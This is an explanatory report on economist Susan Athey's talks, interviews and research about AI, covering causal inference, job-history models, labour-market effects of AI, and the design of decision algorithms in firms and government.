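# Susan Athey's talks and interviews on AI, the economy and policy

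## Susan Athey's career and her view of how AI changes economists' work

Susan Athey is an economist at Stanford University's Graduate School of Business who studies digital markets and the measurement of cause and effect. She took degrees in economics, mathematics and computer science at Duke University, and her early research dealt with auctions, especially government timber sales. That led her into market design, the branch of economics that writes the rules of markets, and she helped British Columbia set up an auction-based system for pricing its timber. In 2007 she became the first woman to win the John Bates Clark Medal, the American Economic Association's prize for economists under forty. Microsoft hired her the same year to help its search engine compete with Google, and she was its consulting chief economist for six years. In 2019 she founded Stanford's Golub Capital Social Impact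 Lab, which builds and tests digital tools with charities, schools, health services and governments. From 2022 to 2024 she was chief economist of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, where, according to J-PAL's *Susan Athey*, she co-led the team that drafted the 2023 Merger Guidelines. She was president of the American Economic Association in 2023 and is co-academic lead of the World Bank's World Development Report 2026 on AI.

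She has also served on the boards of technology companies, which matters when she talks about competition among them. In January 2020, WiDS Worldwide's *Bringing an Economist's Perspective to Data Science with Susan Athey* (2020) listed her on the boards of Expedia, Lending Club, Rover, Turo and Ripple. SafeGraph's *Susan Athey* (2021) lists all of these except Rover. Her faculty page, Stanford Graduate School of Business' *Susan Athey*, mentions only that she "has served" on the boards of several technology firms, without naming them, so it is unclear whether she still holds a seat.

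Her earlier interviews are mostly about how machine learning would change economics. They include EconTalk's *Susan Athey on Machine Learning, Big Data, and Causation* (12 September 2016), an interview with Microsoft Research in 2018, a long conversation in the February 2019 newsletter of a Toulouse research network, and the World of DaaS podcast of 29 July 2021. From 2024 her interviews turn to AI and the wider economy. She spoke with Jonathan Levin, then dean of Stanford Graduate School of Business, on 17 May 2024, according to Recall's *"Economics & AI" Fireside Chat* (2024). The school recorded her episode of its If/Then podcast on 16 December 2024 and released it on 2 April 2025, the same month her presidential address to the American Economic Association appeared in print. Stanford Engineering's *The future of the innovation economy* was recorded live in New York with the computer scientist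 Fei-Fei Li and the economist Neale Mahoney.

### Prediction and causation

Most of what Athey says about AI in economics rests on the distinction between prediction and causal inference. *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (Athey 2019) explains it with hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 100-room hotel charges $100 on a quiet Tuesday and fills 60 rooms, then charges $200 during a trade fair and fills 95. A program trained on data from many such nights will learn that high prices go with full hotels. A rival chain that can look up the prices but not the bookings can reasonably use this pattern to estimate how full the hotel is.

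The hotel's owner instead wants to know what would happen if every price went up by 5%. Perhaps the hotel would fill 57 rooms at $105 on the quiet Tuesday and 93 rooms at $210 on the night of the trade fair, fewer than before on both nights. The more expensive night would still be the fuller one, because the trade fair both fills rooms and pushes up the price. The records therefore show occupancy rising with price, even though raising prices would lower occupancy.

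In the chapter, Athey uses "machine learning" to mean algorithms that try many models and keep the one that best fits data held back from training. This check suits the rival chain but misleads the owner. The held-back nights show the same pattern of prices and occupancy as the rest, so a model that correctly estimated that raising prices empties rooms would fit them worse than the naive model. Economists doing causal inference (estimating what an action changes, rather than predicting what will happen anyway) therefore deliberately give up predictive accuracy. They use only price changes unrelated to demand, such as prices the hotel set at random or a rise that followed a jump in its costs.

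Athey is firm that machine learning does little for this step, which economists call identification. It involves determining whether they could learn the effect even with unlimited data, which depends on assumptions they usually cannot test with the data. A wrong assumption biases the training data and the test data in the same way.

Machine learning helps afterwards, partly by adjusting flexibly for a large number of background variables. It can also help find out whom an action affects most, a use that runs through Athey's later work. The treatment effect for people with characteristics x is the average difference between their outcome with the action and their outcome without it, or τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]. Nobody observes both outcomes for the same person, so an algorithm has no true individual effects to train on. A researcher who checks a hundred subgroups will also find a few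 with seemingly large effects by luck. One remedy is to let an algorithm search for the groups in one part of the data and then measure the effects in another part, which keeps the margins of error valid. Athey and the econometrician Guido Imbens, her husband, published a method for finding such groups in 2016, and she later used similar methods to study which workers lost most from layoffs in Sweden.

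This matters because firms and governments often aim help at whoever is most at risk. In her interview with TNIT News (2019), Athey gave the example of customers who are about to leave a service. Some are moving out of the area and will leave whatever the company does, so a discount for them is wasted. Ranking people by risk can give quite a different order from ranking them by how much they would benefit, and off-the-shelf prediction tools produce only the risk ranking.

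### CAREER, a model of job histories

Some economic questions do call for prediction, and the lab's best-known AI model is designed for them. *CAREER* (Vafa, Palikot and colleagues, including Athey, 2022) starts from the limits of two kinds of data. The surveys economists use to study working lives represent the population well but follow only thousands of people. Online resumes number in the millions, but they are noisy, lack wages and demographics, and over-represent college graduates.

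CAREER uses both. It is a transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, but it processes sequences of jobs instead of words. Each year of a person's life is one step in the sequence, and unemployment and being out of the labour force count as special kinds of job. The model first estimates whether a person will change jobs, since most people keep the same job from one year to the next, and then which of about 330 occupations those who do change will enter. Vafa and colleagues trained it on nearly 24 million resumes from Zippia, a career-planning company, and then adjusted it using three standard American surveys of 9,000 to 12,000 people each.

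They scored the models by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely jobs a model's prediction leaves open, so lower is better. On the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running survey of American families, CAREER scored 13.9, the best rival model 16.2 and the standard regression economists use 19.0. Training on resumes accounted for the largest part of the gain, but it did not help with fewer than 20,000 resumes. On one of the other surveys, CAREER beat the best rival by 17% for forecasts six years ahead.

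Economists need predictions like CAREER's when they estimate gender or racial differences in unemployment, or when they compare the wages of men and women with similar careers. The usual wage model reduces a career to a few numbers, such as years of full-time work. Vafa and colleagues added CAREER's summary of the whole job history to such a model, and its wage predictions improved in every year they tested. At a 2023 Brookings event, Athey said CAREER also offers a way to study foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks, and how to reduce bias in them. *LABOR-LLM* (2024) later applied large language models to job histories and also re-estimated CAREER.

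Like the rival chain in the hotel example, though, CAREER only makes predictions. Vafa and colleagues call it "a predictive rather than structural model", and it has no separate measure of things like skill. It can detect that cashiers who take a certain course tend to become sales managers, but a ministry could not use it to find out whether paying for the course would turn more cashiers into managers. Vafa and colleagues also warn that skews in the resumes may remain after the model is adjusted to survey data, and they advise users to check its accuracy for each group.

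### Building as well as evaluating

Athey thinks economists should spend more of their time making things. In the 2018 Microsoft Research interview, excerpted in Stanford Graduate School of Business' profile *Susan Athey* (2024), she said the stereotypical economics paper evaluates an existing programme and finds that "stuff doesn't work". She predicted that economists would become more like engineers and "start building things that do work".

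Her first reason is that programmes fail when they are "one size fits all", while many succeed when tailored. As in the earlier point about treatment effects, a programme can have an average effect near zero because it helps one group and wastes the time of another, so an evaluation that reports only the average will make it look ineffective.

The second reason comes from Microsoft's search-advertising business, where Athey found engineers running many randomised experiments at once and approving a batch of product changes in a single meeting after looking at the results. She told TNIT News that she thought, "Wow, this is going to change everything." Some of her colleagues in economics asked why she had sold out, and others dismissed machine learning as "just prediction". She concluded from the experiments that nobody should spend a year testing one grand idea when a digital product allows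 a long series of small, tested changes.

She also thinks economists have something engineers lack when it comes to choosing what to improve. Simison (2019), in *Economist as Engineer*, describes her work with the economist Glenn Ellison on the auctions in which companies bid for advertising space beside search results. Earlier theory had left out the people doing the searches. The auction's rules affect how good the advertisements are, and people give less attention to poor ones, which lowers what advertisers will pay for a click. A team that tuned the auction for this week's revenue could therefore get good results in every experiment it ran and still damage the business.

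Alvin Roth used the phrase "the economist as engineer" in the title of a 2002 article, before Athey took it up. *The Economist as Designer* (2025), a post on a market-design blog, sets that article beside her presidential address. Athey's 2019 chapter includes the idea among sixteen predictions about the profession. In the Toulouse interview she extended it beyond market design to farming advice, online education and government services, and also borrowed the phrase "economist as plumber". Her presidential address is closer to a job description than a prediction. In it, *The Economist as Designer in the Innovation Process*, Athey (2025) lists what economists contribute at each stage of making a digital product: they identify the problem, develop a theory of it, translate goals into measurable outcomes, analyse past data and estimate what would have happened otherwise.

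Lessons from Microsoft are harder to apply at a small charity, which may have only a few hundred users and a goal, such as a steady job, that takes years to show. A search engine has an enormous number of users and gets data on their clicks within days. In an online appendix to the address, *Opportunities and Limitations for Social Impact from Innovation in Digital Products*, Athey acknowledges that a shortage of users and data is among the most common problems, and that lasting social benefit is harder to measure than clicks. Tailoring makes the shortage worse because it splits a small sample into even smaller groups. Her lab has responded by designing experiments for small samples. In Poland, it worked with an organisation that mentored women looking for technology jobs but did not know how to grow. The lab helped develop a version of the mentoring that could reach more people and tested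 it alongside the original. Such cases show that the approach can work, but because the lab chose its own partners, they are weak evidence of how often it would.

Athey argues in the appendix that a working product is also a laboratory, in reply to some economists who would object that tweaking an app is not research. For example, an Indian company that makes an English reading app ran a contest for its pupils. The result helped the company and was also relevant to an old question in psychology, whether rewarding children for reading spoils their enjoyment of it later.

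### What building has to do with policy

Athey also makes a financial argument for building software. It is expensive to write but cheap to provide to more users, so whoever pays the fixed cost can serve many people, including poor people. Private firms often decline to pay it because the benefit to society may be orders of magnitude larger than anything they could charge. A university lab can build the software instead, and a government or foundation can fund the work without having to organise much on the ground. She sees tools that help workers do their jobs or find better ones as natural candidates.

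The appendix also lists obstacles to this. Each use of a large language model costs money. Users have to hear about a product, and the makers of a financial advice app may have to bid against banks for advertising space. Schools and hospitals want proof before they adopt a product, but getting that proof requires one of them to try it first. Athey calls this a "chicken-and-egg" problem and suggests teaming up early with an organisation that already has users.

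In the If/Then interview, written up by McDowell (2025), she said she moves back and forth between these projects and large policy questions, and that the projects give her confidence about what to expect "from the policy perspective". That seems right for some kinds of policy, since someone who has tried to get a tool into a clinic knows things about adoption that no dataset contains. It is less clear what such a project could teach about AI's effect on national employment, and in the same interview she treated macroeconomic effects and open models as a separate set of questions.

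She also said there that AI may make helpful tools "too easy to build", and that somebody will then have to pick out the good ones from a large number. This partly undercuts her own argument, because if she is right, the fixed cost that universities ought to cover is increasingly the cost of testing.

### The dispute over Jason Furman's claim

In the autumn of 2026 economists began to argue in public about how much of their own work AI could take over. Jason Furman, a Harvard professor who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers from 2013 to early 2017, had just launched Econvitals, a website of economic data and analysis that he built in his spare time, mostly with Anthropic's Claude. He told Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, that if he had to choose between today's AI systems and 20 council staff who held or were heading for doctorates, he would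 "somewhat regretfully and sadly" take the AI. He made an exception for meetings and for dealing with the press and Congress, and said AI was still less creative than the best humans.

The reaction was mostly hostile, and on 1 November Furman (2026) went further in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*. He wrote that about ten people with AI could now do most of what the council's staff of roughly 35 did when he ran it. He thinks AI under senior direction could do 95% of his own first job there, under President Clinton, which consisted of short analyses, memos on new data, forecasts, and drafts of reports and speeches. In his view, it could not do the chair's job, which is largely talking to people. He thinks the mix of tasks matters more than rank. Junior staff at the National Economic Council, a neighbouring White House office, run meetings and build coalitions, and he considers most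 of them safer than even quite senior economists at his old council.

Irwin's account of the replies does not mention Athey, but her list of what economists contribute is a good test of how far Furman's claim extends. The claim plainly covers the analysis of past data, as she anticipated in her 2019 chapter, which compares machine-learning algorithms to "automated research assistants" that work faster than human ones. The claim also covers much of the building. She notes in the appendix that AI coding tools have made software cheaper to write, and Econvitals is a product that one professor made with little help.

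AI can do some of the work of estimating what would have happened otherwise. It can run the statistics, and in principle it could also come up with the idea of using a hotel's cost changes to isolate the effect of its prices. But somebody still has to persuade the hotel to vary its prices at random, or a ministry to try two versions of a service. Furman's experience is weak evidence either way, because the work he describes at the council was analysis and advice, and its staff were not running experiments on products.

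Furman's evidence is least relevant to the choice of goals. In *Will AI replace RAs/Professors/Economists?*, a lecture at Emory University, Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026) divides knowledge work into producing something, checking that it is correct, and judging whether it was what anyone wanted. Furman's examples, such as competent papers from short prompts and facts that hold up after other AI agents check them, concern the first two. Athey's advertising auction is a failure of the third kind, because the team could have gotten every number right and still pursued the wrong metric.

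Jared Bernstein, who chaired the council under President Biden, doubts that the analysis can be separated so neatly from the judgement. In replies collected in *Economic policy vets see risks in AI overreliance* (Irwin, 2026), he calls the council's work "highly bespoke" because a president's staff want to know how a jobs report fits their agenda and that afternoon's trip to Iowa. His point is fair for the memos Furman would hand over to machines. But Furman would keep some people in the building, in constant conversation with the rest of the administration, and they could give the machines that context. He and Bernstein disagree mainly about how many people that would take.

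Casey Mulligan, who was on the council's staff in President Trump's first term, reports experience that suggests the opposite. He built AI tools at two federal offices and found that "we needed more economists rather than fewer", because faster research created more demand for it. The flood of untested tools that Athey worries about would also increase the need for economists, since they would have more products to evaluate. Mulligan's evidence comes from only two offices, though Furman says his own essay contains almost no data.

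Claudia Sahm, a former Federal Reserve economist, raised the objection that poses the biggest problem for Athey's own plans. She pointed out that Furman's junior staff went on to run policy institutes and serve in later administrations, which no model will do. Athey's lab depends on the same kind of apprenticeship. It brings in students from several disciplines, and Athey sees their training as one reason for universities to build things. If AI takes over the routine analysis, those students will have to learn the trade some other way. Some have already worked directly with partner organisations, designing experiments to measure whether a product's features helped anyone. Furman expects people to keep tasks like dealing with partners, but he gives no such assurance about designing experiments.

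## Jobs and productivity: slow change overall, fast losses in particular places

Athey thinks AI will change the overall economy slowly, but she expects junior workers to struggle in many occupations besides economics. In *Job transition with AI will not be as dramatic as feared*, an interview with Chitravanshi and Mishra (2025), she predicted a mostly mild transition but said "it will be bad" for some groups, such as entry-level workers and call centres.

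Athey argues that an AI system that can perform a task has no economic effect until somebody builds it into a business, a hospital or a government office. Even then, speeding up one step usually leaves a slower step holding up the work, so the organisation gains little until it reorganises the rest. Most organisations do this slowly, so national output and employment change slowly too. But a firm can stop hiring, or automate a service that already runs on software, without reorganising much, and the people who do that work lose out early.

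### Bottlenecks

On a panel at the Stanford Leadership Forum in 2026, Athey used drug discovery to illustrate the problem. AI can propose far more promising molecules than before, but researchers still have to test each drug on people and a regulator has to approve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that laboratories find 50 candidates a year and hospitals can run trials on 20. If AI increases the number of candidates to 500, hospitals can still test only 20. The extra candidates help only if they let researchers pick a better 20. They also make it more worthwhile to pay for new trial capacity, and Athey expects that investment to come eventually. But some of the changes would need an act of Congress, and she noted that politics can block them even when the economic return is very high.

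She sees the same pattern in the history of general-purpose technologies, which many industries can use but whose full benefits come only after those industries reorganise. At the New York event that Stanford Engineering recorded, she said electricity and the personal computer had profound local effects long before they made much difference to economic growth. According to *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 evidence review by the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR), firms invested heavily in computers in the 1980s, but the returns did not appear in productivity statistics until the late 1990s, after firms had also paid for software, retraining and reorganisation.

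AI is still early on that path. About 20% of American firms use it, according to the Census Bureau survey that SIEPR cites, and only 5% report any effect on their employment, with as many reporting gains as losses. Since 2022, unemployment has risen by 0.77 percentage points in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI and by 0.85 points in the least exposed fifth. At a November 2025 forum described in SIEPR's *Cutting through the AI noise*, the head of a lighting company said the technology was easier than "the changing-the-company part". These findings fit Athey's argument, but they don't show how long the change will take, because the early figures might look much the same whether the main effects arrive in three years or in thirty.

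### What cheap software changes

Athey thinks economists talk too little about software development as a general-purpose technology in its own right. Software lets a firm grow without a manager directly supervising everyone, but it has always carried a large fixed cost. A restaurant that runs on paper or WhatsApp is too small to justify the expense. Larger firms put up with clunky systems because they are so hard to replace. She told the New York audience that five or ten years ago she might have warned a bank in Wisconsin not to expect quick returns from a big investment in machine learning, because it would struggle to hire the people it needed and organise its data.

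AI that writes code removes much of this cost. A firm still has to decide what it wants, choose a product, and persuade and train its staff to use it, which is why Athey does not expect even a good, cheap tool for nurses to spread around the world within a year. But a firm that can replace its software cheaply has less reason to spend a long time choosing it, so the lower cost may speed up some decisions as well as the coding.

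She therefore expects cheap software to create work before it destroys any. At the Leadership Forum she estimated that digitising the world's organisations, or rebuilding their existing systems, would take at least ten years. Her business students were getting more messages about jobs as a "forward deployed product manager", who fits a technology company's product to a customer's business, than about any other job. The figures for programmers partly support her view. SIEPR reports that job advertisements for software developers have grown faster over the past year than those for other occupations. But young developers have lost jobs since late 2022, so most of the new demand seems to be for experienced developers.

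### Entry-level workers

Athey attributes the early losses among junior workers to firms' uncertainty. "The easiest change to make is to stop hiring entry-level workers," she told Chitravanshi and Mishra, because firms do not know what they want those workers to do. A hiring freeze requires no new software or reorganisation, so the usual bottlenecks do not delay it. On this account, junior jobs could disappear before AI has taken over the work.

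The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, compared employment in occupations where AI can do many of the tasks with employment in occupations where it can do few. Their follow-up, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), extends the data to June 2026. Since November 2022, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds has fallen by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grown by about 10% in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations is therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other occupations (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and the researchers found no widespread loss of jobs across the economy.

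The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, as Athey's explanation would predict. But some of the loss probably comes from AI doing work that juniors used to do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the declines mostly in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, especially those that require the kind of knowledge found in textbooks and written procedures. If uncertainty were the only cause, firms would also have cut junior hiring where AI mainly helps people do their work.

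Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not treat their figures as proof that AI caused the decline. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of the trends began before generative AI, and the gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, when AI models could do much less than they can now. SIEPR notes that when the analysis controls for such factors, the declines become notable only from 2024. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports that the European Central Bank and the OECD attribute most of the weakness in youth employment to the business cycle and a long-running skills mismatch. But the gap has kept widening well after interest rates peaked, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a British study in which firms with high exposure to AI slowed their hiring, especially for junior posts. AI is a plausible cause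 of part of the gap, but nobody has yet measured how large that part is.

Sahm's worry about where senior economists will come from applies to other professions too. Speakers at the SIEPR forum called cutting junior hiring "eating your seed corn" and gave law firms as an example.

### Call centres

For 10 or 15 years, Athey has used call centres as her main example of sudden automation. In the If/Then interview published by McDowell, she explained that call-centre workers already answer calls using software linked to the company's databases, and that the companies already record the calls. A company that wants to replace its agents therefore has the training data and most of the technical connections it needs. Call centres are alike in this respect, so she expects many to automate at about the same time.

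The location of call centres makes the danger worse. Some regions that had lost their mines or factories attracted call centres because wages and living costs there were low. If those jobs go too, people spend less at local restaurants and hairdressers, property loses value, and the area can collapse "for the second time". Athey included local downward spirals of this kind in her bad scenario for AI in her 2024 slides, *Opportunities and Challenges for AI Adoption*. In New York, Neale Mahoney compared the situation to that of American factory towns, which quickly lost jobs to automation and competition from China. Athey thinks the United States could recover from such losses better than some other countries.

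A study of a large company's call centre by Brynjolfsson, Lindsey Raymond and a colleague seems to support a more hopeful view. The company introduced an AI assistant to help agents deal with customers. According to SIEPR, the agents became 15% more productive overall, and novices and less skilled agents resolved 30% more problems per hour. The most skilled agents did not improve, and the quality of their answers fell slightly.

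Better productivity does not protect an agent's job if the number of calls stays the same. A centre whose agents each resolve 15% more problems per hour can handle the same calls with 13% fewer hours of work (1 − 1/1.15). The study was also about a tool that assists agents, whereas Athey worries about systems that answer calls themselves. It shows that AI can make an inexperienced person better at the job, which matters for her hopes about nursing and teaching, but it is little help in predicting how many agents companies will want.

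There is not yet much evidence for the sudden closures she predicts. In the ADP data, employment of young customer service representatives has fallen since late 2022, while employment of older ones has held steady or grown. That looks more like companies leaving junior vacancies unfilled than whole centres shutting down. However, the SIEPR charts follow only firms that stayed in the data for five years, so they would miss a company that closed. The loss of a few centres in small towns would also hardly show in national figures.

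### What happened to Swedish workers who lost their jobs

Athey's research on job loss uses data from Sweden. In the If/Then interview she described it as a study of "about 22,000 layoffs", but *The Heterogeneous Earnings Impact of Job Loss Across Workers, Establishments, and Markets* (Athey, Simon and colleagues, 2023) covers about 180,000 people who lost their jobs when some 21,000 workplaces closed between 1997 and 2014.

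The workers whose workplaces closed were aged 24 to 60 and had been in their jobs for at least three years. The researchers matched each of them with three similar workers whose workplace had stayed open and compared the two groups' earnings for up to ten years. Closures are useful because a firm may dismiss an individual for reasons that would have lowered that person's earnings anyway, while a closure affects everyone at the workplace. The comparison still assumes that matching workers on characteristics such as age, schooling, past pay and local unemployment captured all the differences that mattered.

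To find out who lost most, the researchers used the generalized random forest, which builds on the group-finding method that Athey published with Imbens. It repeatedly splits workers into groups, choosing splits that make the effect of job loss differ most between groups, and combines the results. To guard against flukes, the researchers ranked each worker with a model that had not used data from that worker's own closure.

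On average, displaced workers earned 24% less than matched workers in the first year and 8% less after ten years. The hardest-hit tenth lost 46% in the first year, and the least affected tenth lost 5.9%. Athey said the worst-hit "10 or 20 percent" lost 40 to 45% in the first year and were still down by about 15% ten years later. Her first-year range is close to the paper's figure. Her ten-year figure is plausible because the hardest-hit tenth lost 2.43 years' worth of their former pay over the decade, or about 24% a year on average, so a loss that began at 46% would have fallen below 24% by the end.

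Age and schooling were two of the strongest predictors of lost earnings. Older workers who had not finished secondary school lost over 40% of their earnings in the first year, while young graduates lost under 10%. The hardest-hit workers were also more likely to have routine jobs, to work in manufacturing and to live in thinly populated areas with high unemployment. Most of their loss came from not finding another job, and hardly any group moved elsewhere for work. Poor local and industry conditions hurt vulnerable workers much more than resilient ones, which supports Athey's concern about former mining towns. She concludes that retraining may suit younger workers but people near the end of their careers may need a different kind of help.

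The study is more useful for estimating what people lose when they lose a job than for predicting whose jobs AI will take. The young, educated people who recovered fastest in Sweden resemble those now falling behind in the American payroll data. These findings are compatible because the Swedish study covered workers with three years in the job, which excludes people no firm ever hired. The Swedish results may also be too encouraging for occupations that AI automates everywhere at once. The more resilient workers there often found new jobs in their old industry, and a call-centre agent could not do that if every call centre had automated. Swedish taxes and benefits also replaced 71% of the lost earnings of the hardest-hit tenth, and workers in many other countries would not have that support.

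### Who pays for useful work

Athey calls the claim that there will not be enough jobs "not a well-defined statement". She means that there is no fixed amount of useful work. A larger population needs more child care, elder care, health care and teaching, and most people would benefit from more of these than they get now. She imagines patients talking to their doctor once a month and having their treatment adjusted. In her view, the number of such jobs depends on whether the people who need the services can pay for them or the government will. AI could help by letting people with less training do this work safely.

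Her argument assumes that care will continue to need people, as it plainly does now. Nela Richardson, ADP's chief economist, told the Leadership Forum panel that education and health care had supplied three of every four new American jobs over the previous two years, with home health aides gaining the most, and she credited an ageing population. Fei-Fei Li pointed out in New York that a nurse in a nursing home does hundreds of different tasks a day and that AI will help with only some of them. But today's hiring is weak evidence about what machines will be able to do in twenty years, and Athey concedes that an AI coach on a phone may be good enough for exercise. Her monthly talk with a doctor is also mostly conversation, which AI can take over much more easily than washing or lifting a patient.

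Displaced workers would also have to be able to move into care work. Many of the hardest-hit workers in Sweden did not move into new jobs, though they lacked the AI tools Athey has in mind.

Governments already fund much of this work, and Athey says they could fund more of it if the public supports redistribution. Mohamed El-Erian, an economist who spoke at the SIEPR forum, fears a future in which output rises while employment falls. The country could then afford the extra carers, but a government that relied on taxing wages would have to raise the money elsewhere, for instance by taxing profits. Athey's point is a good answer to the worry that useful work will run out, but it does not address the fear many people have that too few jobs will pay enough to live on.

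### Forecasts of much faster automation

Tamay Besiroglu, who sat on the Leadership Forum panel with Athey, expects AI to automate most of the work in the US economy within one to three decades. He expects the country to spend more on computing than on human workers by then. He co-founded Mechanize, which builds the practice environments that AI laboratories use to train and test models on office work, so he knows the technology well and has a commercial interest in its success. For the next one to five years, he expects only that gradual automation will continue, which is close to Athey's view.

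They differ more about where the process leads. Besiroglu argued that earlier programming tools took over parts of a software engineer's job and left the rest to people, whereas AI will eventually be able to do all of it. The existence of bottlenecks suggests that change will be slow, but not that people will always be needed at the slow steps. Besiroglu also reported that most applicants who use AI on Mechanize's hiring test do worse than the AI does alone, because they interfere with it. If that becomes common, employers will have less reason to do what Athey hopes and pair people with AI. Mechanize is still hiring about fifty junior engineers this year, though, and it picks people who work well with AI.

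The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects much faster progress. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of 10 November 2026, all the authors said that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These are forecasts of capability, so Athey could accept them and still expect hospitals and banks to change slowly. But her argument would be somewhat weaker, because such an AI could also choose a firm's software, redesign its work and train its staff. The remaining delays would come mainly from physical work, the law, and people's reluctance to hand over control.

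AI laboratories are a good place to look for an early speed-up, since they build the tools and have strong reasons to use them. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant acceleration in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. Athey's argument would predict this when coding becomes much easier and other steps do not. Yet in an interview published on 29 November, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in its growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

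Both statements can be true if progress is getting harder, because AI's help might then be keeping it on trend. The October report deserves more weight on whether progress had sped up by then, since it used an internal index of capability and a count of code changes, but it cannot rule out a more recent acceleration. The AI Futures Project's main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which could be true even if the pace at Google is steady.

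## Algorithms that make decisions in firms and government

Firms and governments use algorithms to make many small decisions, such as which advertisement to show, whom to offer a discount and which applicant to interview. Athey thinks the choice of goal affects how well these systems work more than the details of the algorithm do. As WiDS Worldwide summarised her view in January 2020, success depends on people who know the field and on social scientists who think about long-term objectives and how to measure them.

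An algorithm improves whatever number its owner chooses, and owners tend to choose one they can measure quickly. Athey's 2019 chapter gives the example of Facebook, whose tool for advertisers in 2017 optimised for clicks rather than for the difference an advertisement makes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shoe shop can advertise to 1,000 regular customers or to 1,000 strangers. Among the regulars, 100 click and 50 buy, but 48 would have bought anyway. Among the strangers, 20 click and 10 buy, but only 2 would have bought anyway. A system that maximises clicks will choose the regulars and gain the shop 2 extra sales instead of 8, and making it better at predicting clicks would not correct this.

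In *Digitization and Artificial Intelligence*, her slides for a talk on policy, Athey suggests how online marketplaces could get closer to the results they want. Customer ratings are noisy, biased and often missing. A ride-hailing company could instead survey a sample of passengers, train a model to estimate satisfaction from data it already collects, such as how the car brakes, and use the estimates to coach drivers. But the estimate is only a proxy for a good ride, and drivers who learn what raises it may try to improve their score rather than the ride.

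### Risk and benefit

Organizations often choose the wrong objective by sending help to whoever is most at risk, a mistake Athey illustrated with departing customers. Suppose a city can afford to help 100 tenants avoid eviction. Helping 100 high-risk tenants would lower evictions among them from 60 to 58, while helping 100 lower-risk tenants would lower them from 30 to 15. If the city ranks tenants by risk, it prevents 2 evictions, when the same money could have prevented 15. It would make this mistake even if its risk model were perfectly accurate.

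In her 2017 *Science* article, *Beyond prediction*, Athey described several gaps between making a prediction and making a decision. Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, reports that at one firm she cited, only half of the customers most likely to leave were also among those the firm's efforts would influence most. Athey also gave the example of hip replacement. A model can identify patients who will probably die too soon to benefit from the operation, which is a good reason not to operate on them, but it cannot identify which of the other patients would benefit most.

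In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge* (2023), Athey, Keleher and Spiess compared the two approaches using data on more than 53,000 community-college students in New York. The City University of New York and ideas42, a behavioural-science non-profit, had texted and emailed randomly chosen students to remind them to renew their applications for federal financial aid. In 2017 the reminders raised the share who applied by the June deadline from 37% to 43%. The researchers then estimated the effect of reminding only half the students. Choosing those least likely to apply did very poorly. The best rule gave priority to students with a middling chance of applying and achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

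The middle might do best because of how a reminder changes the odds of applying. If it multiplies everyone's odds by 1.3, a 50% chance rises to nearly 57%, while a 10% chance rises to about 13% and a 90% chance to 92%. Prediction was still useful when combined with an experiment. Athey and colleagues used a model of this kind, which starts from an ordinary prediction of who will apply and uses the experiment to estimate how much a reminder changes it. Their more flexible method, which estimated each student's benefit directly, achieved about 68%, with a margin of error wide enough to include 75%.

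In other cases the people at highest risk do benefit most. Athey's slides describe an experiment that gave randomly chosen drivers an app meant to improve their driving. It helped a little on average and much more among those who had driven badly before. Nobody could have known in advance that struggling drivers would respond well while struggling students would respond badly. An organisation can build a risk model from its old records, but it has to run an experiment to find out who benefits, which helps explain why so many only predict risk.

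A city might also have a moral reason to help the high-risk tenants first, perhaps because they are poorer and an eviction does them more harm. In the illustration, each of their evictions would have to be more than 7.5 times as bad (15 ÷ 2) to justify this. The city can get the 15 and the 2 from an experiment, but it has to decide for itself how much worse one family's eviction is than another's.

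### When AI writes the applications and reads them

Employers have used software for years to screen applicants, and applicants can now use AI to write to employers. In the If/Then interview published by McDowell, Athey said she used to get an email perhaps every other week from a student explaining how well their interests matched her research. She now gets one every other day, many clearly written by ChatGPT, and deletes most of them.

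Before AI, a student's email to Athey worked as a signal, an action that gives others credible information because it takes effort or is hard to fake. Suppose a thoughtful email takes three hours to write. A student with a one-in-five chance of a place might write one, but a student with a one-in-a-thousand chance would not. Athey could therefore learn something about the sender just from receiving the email. If AI cuts the three hours to a minute, both students will write to her, and probably to two hundred other professors.

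Data from Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire people for short projects, show the same thing happening to job applications. Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, found that employers would pay considerably more for workers who tailored their applications to the job, but only before language models became available. They then simulated a market in which written applications reveal nothing about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often, and the least able fifth 14% more often, than in the market before language models. These figures depend on the simulation's assumptions.

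*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) has more direct evidence, because the same website gave only some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access tailored their letters more closely. But after the tool arrived, the correlation between tailoring and hearing back from an employer fell by 52%, and employers paid more attention to workers' job histories instead. This makes sense for employers, but it is bad for people with no job history yet, who already have the most trouble getting hired.

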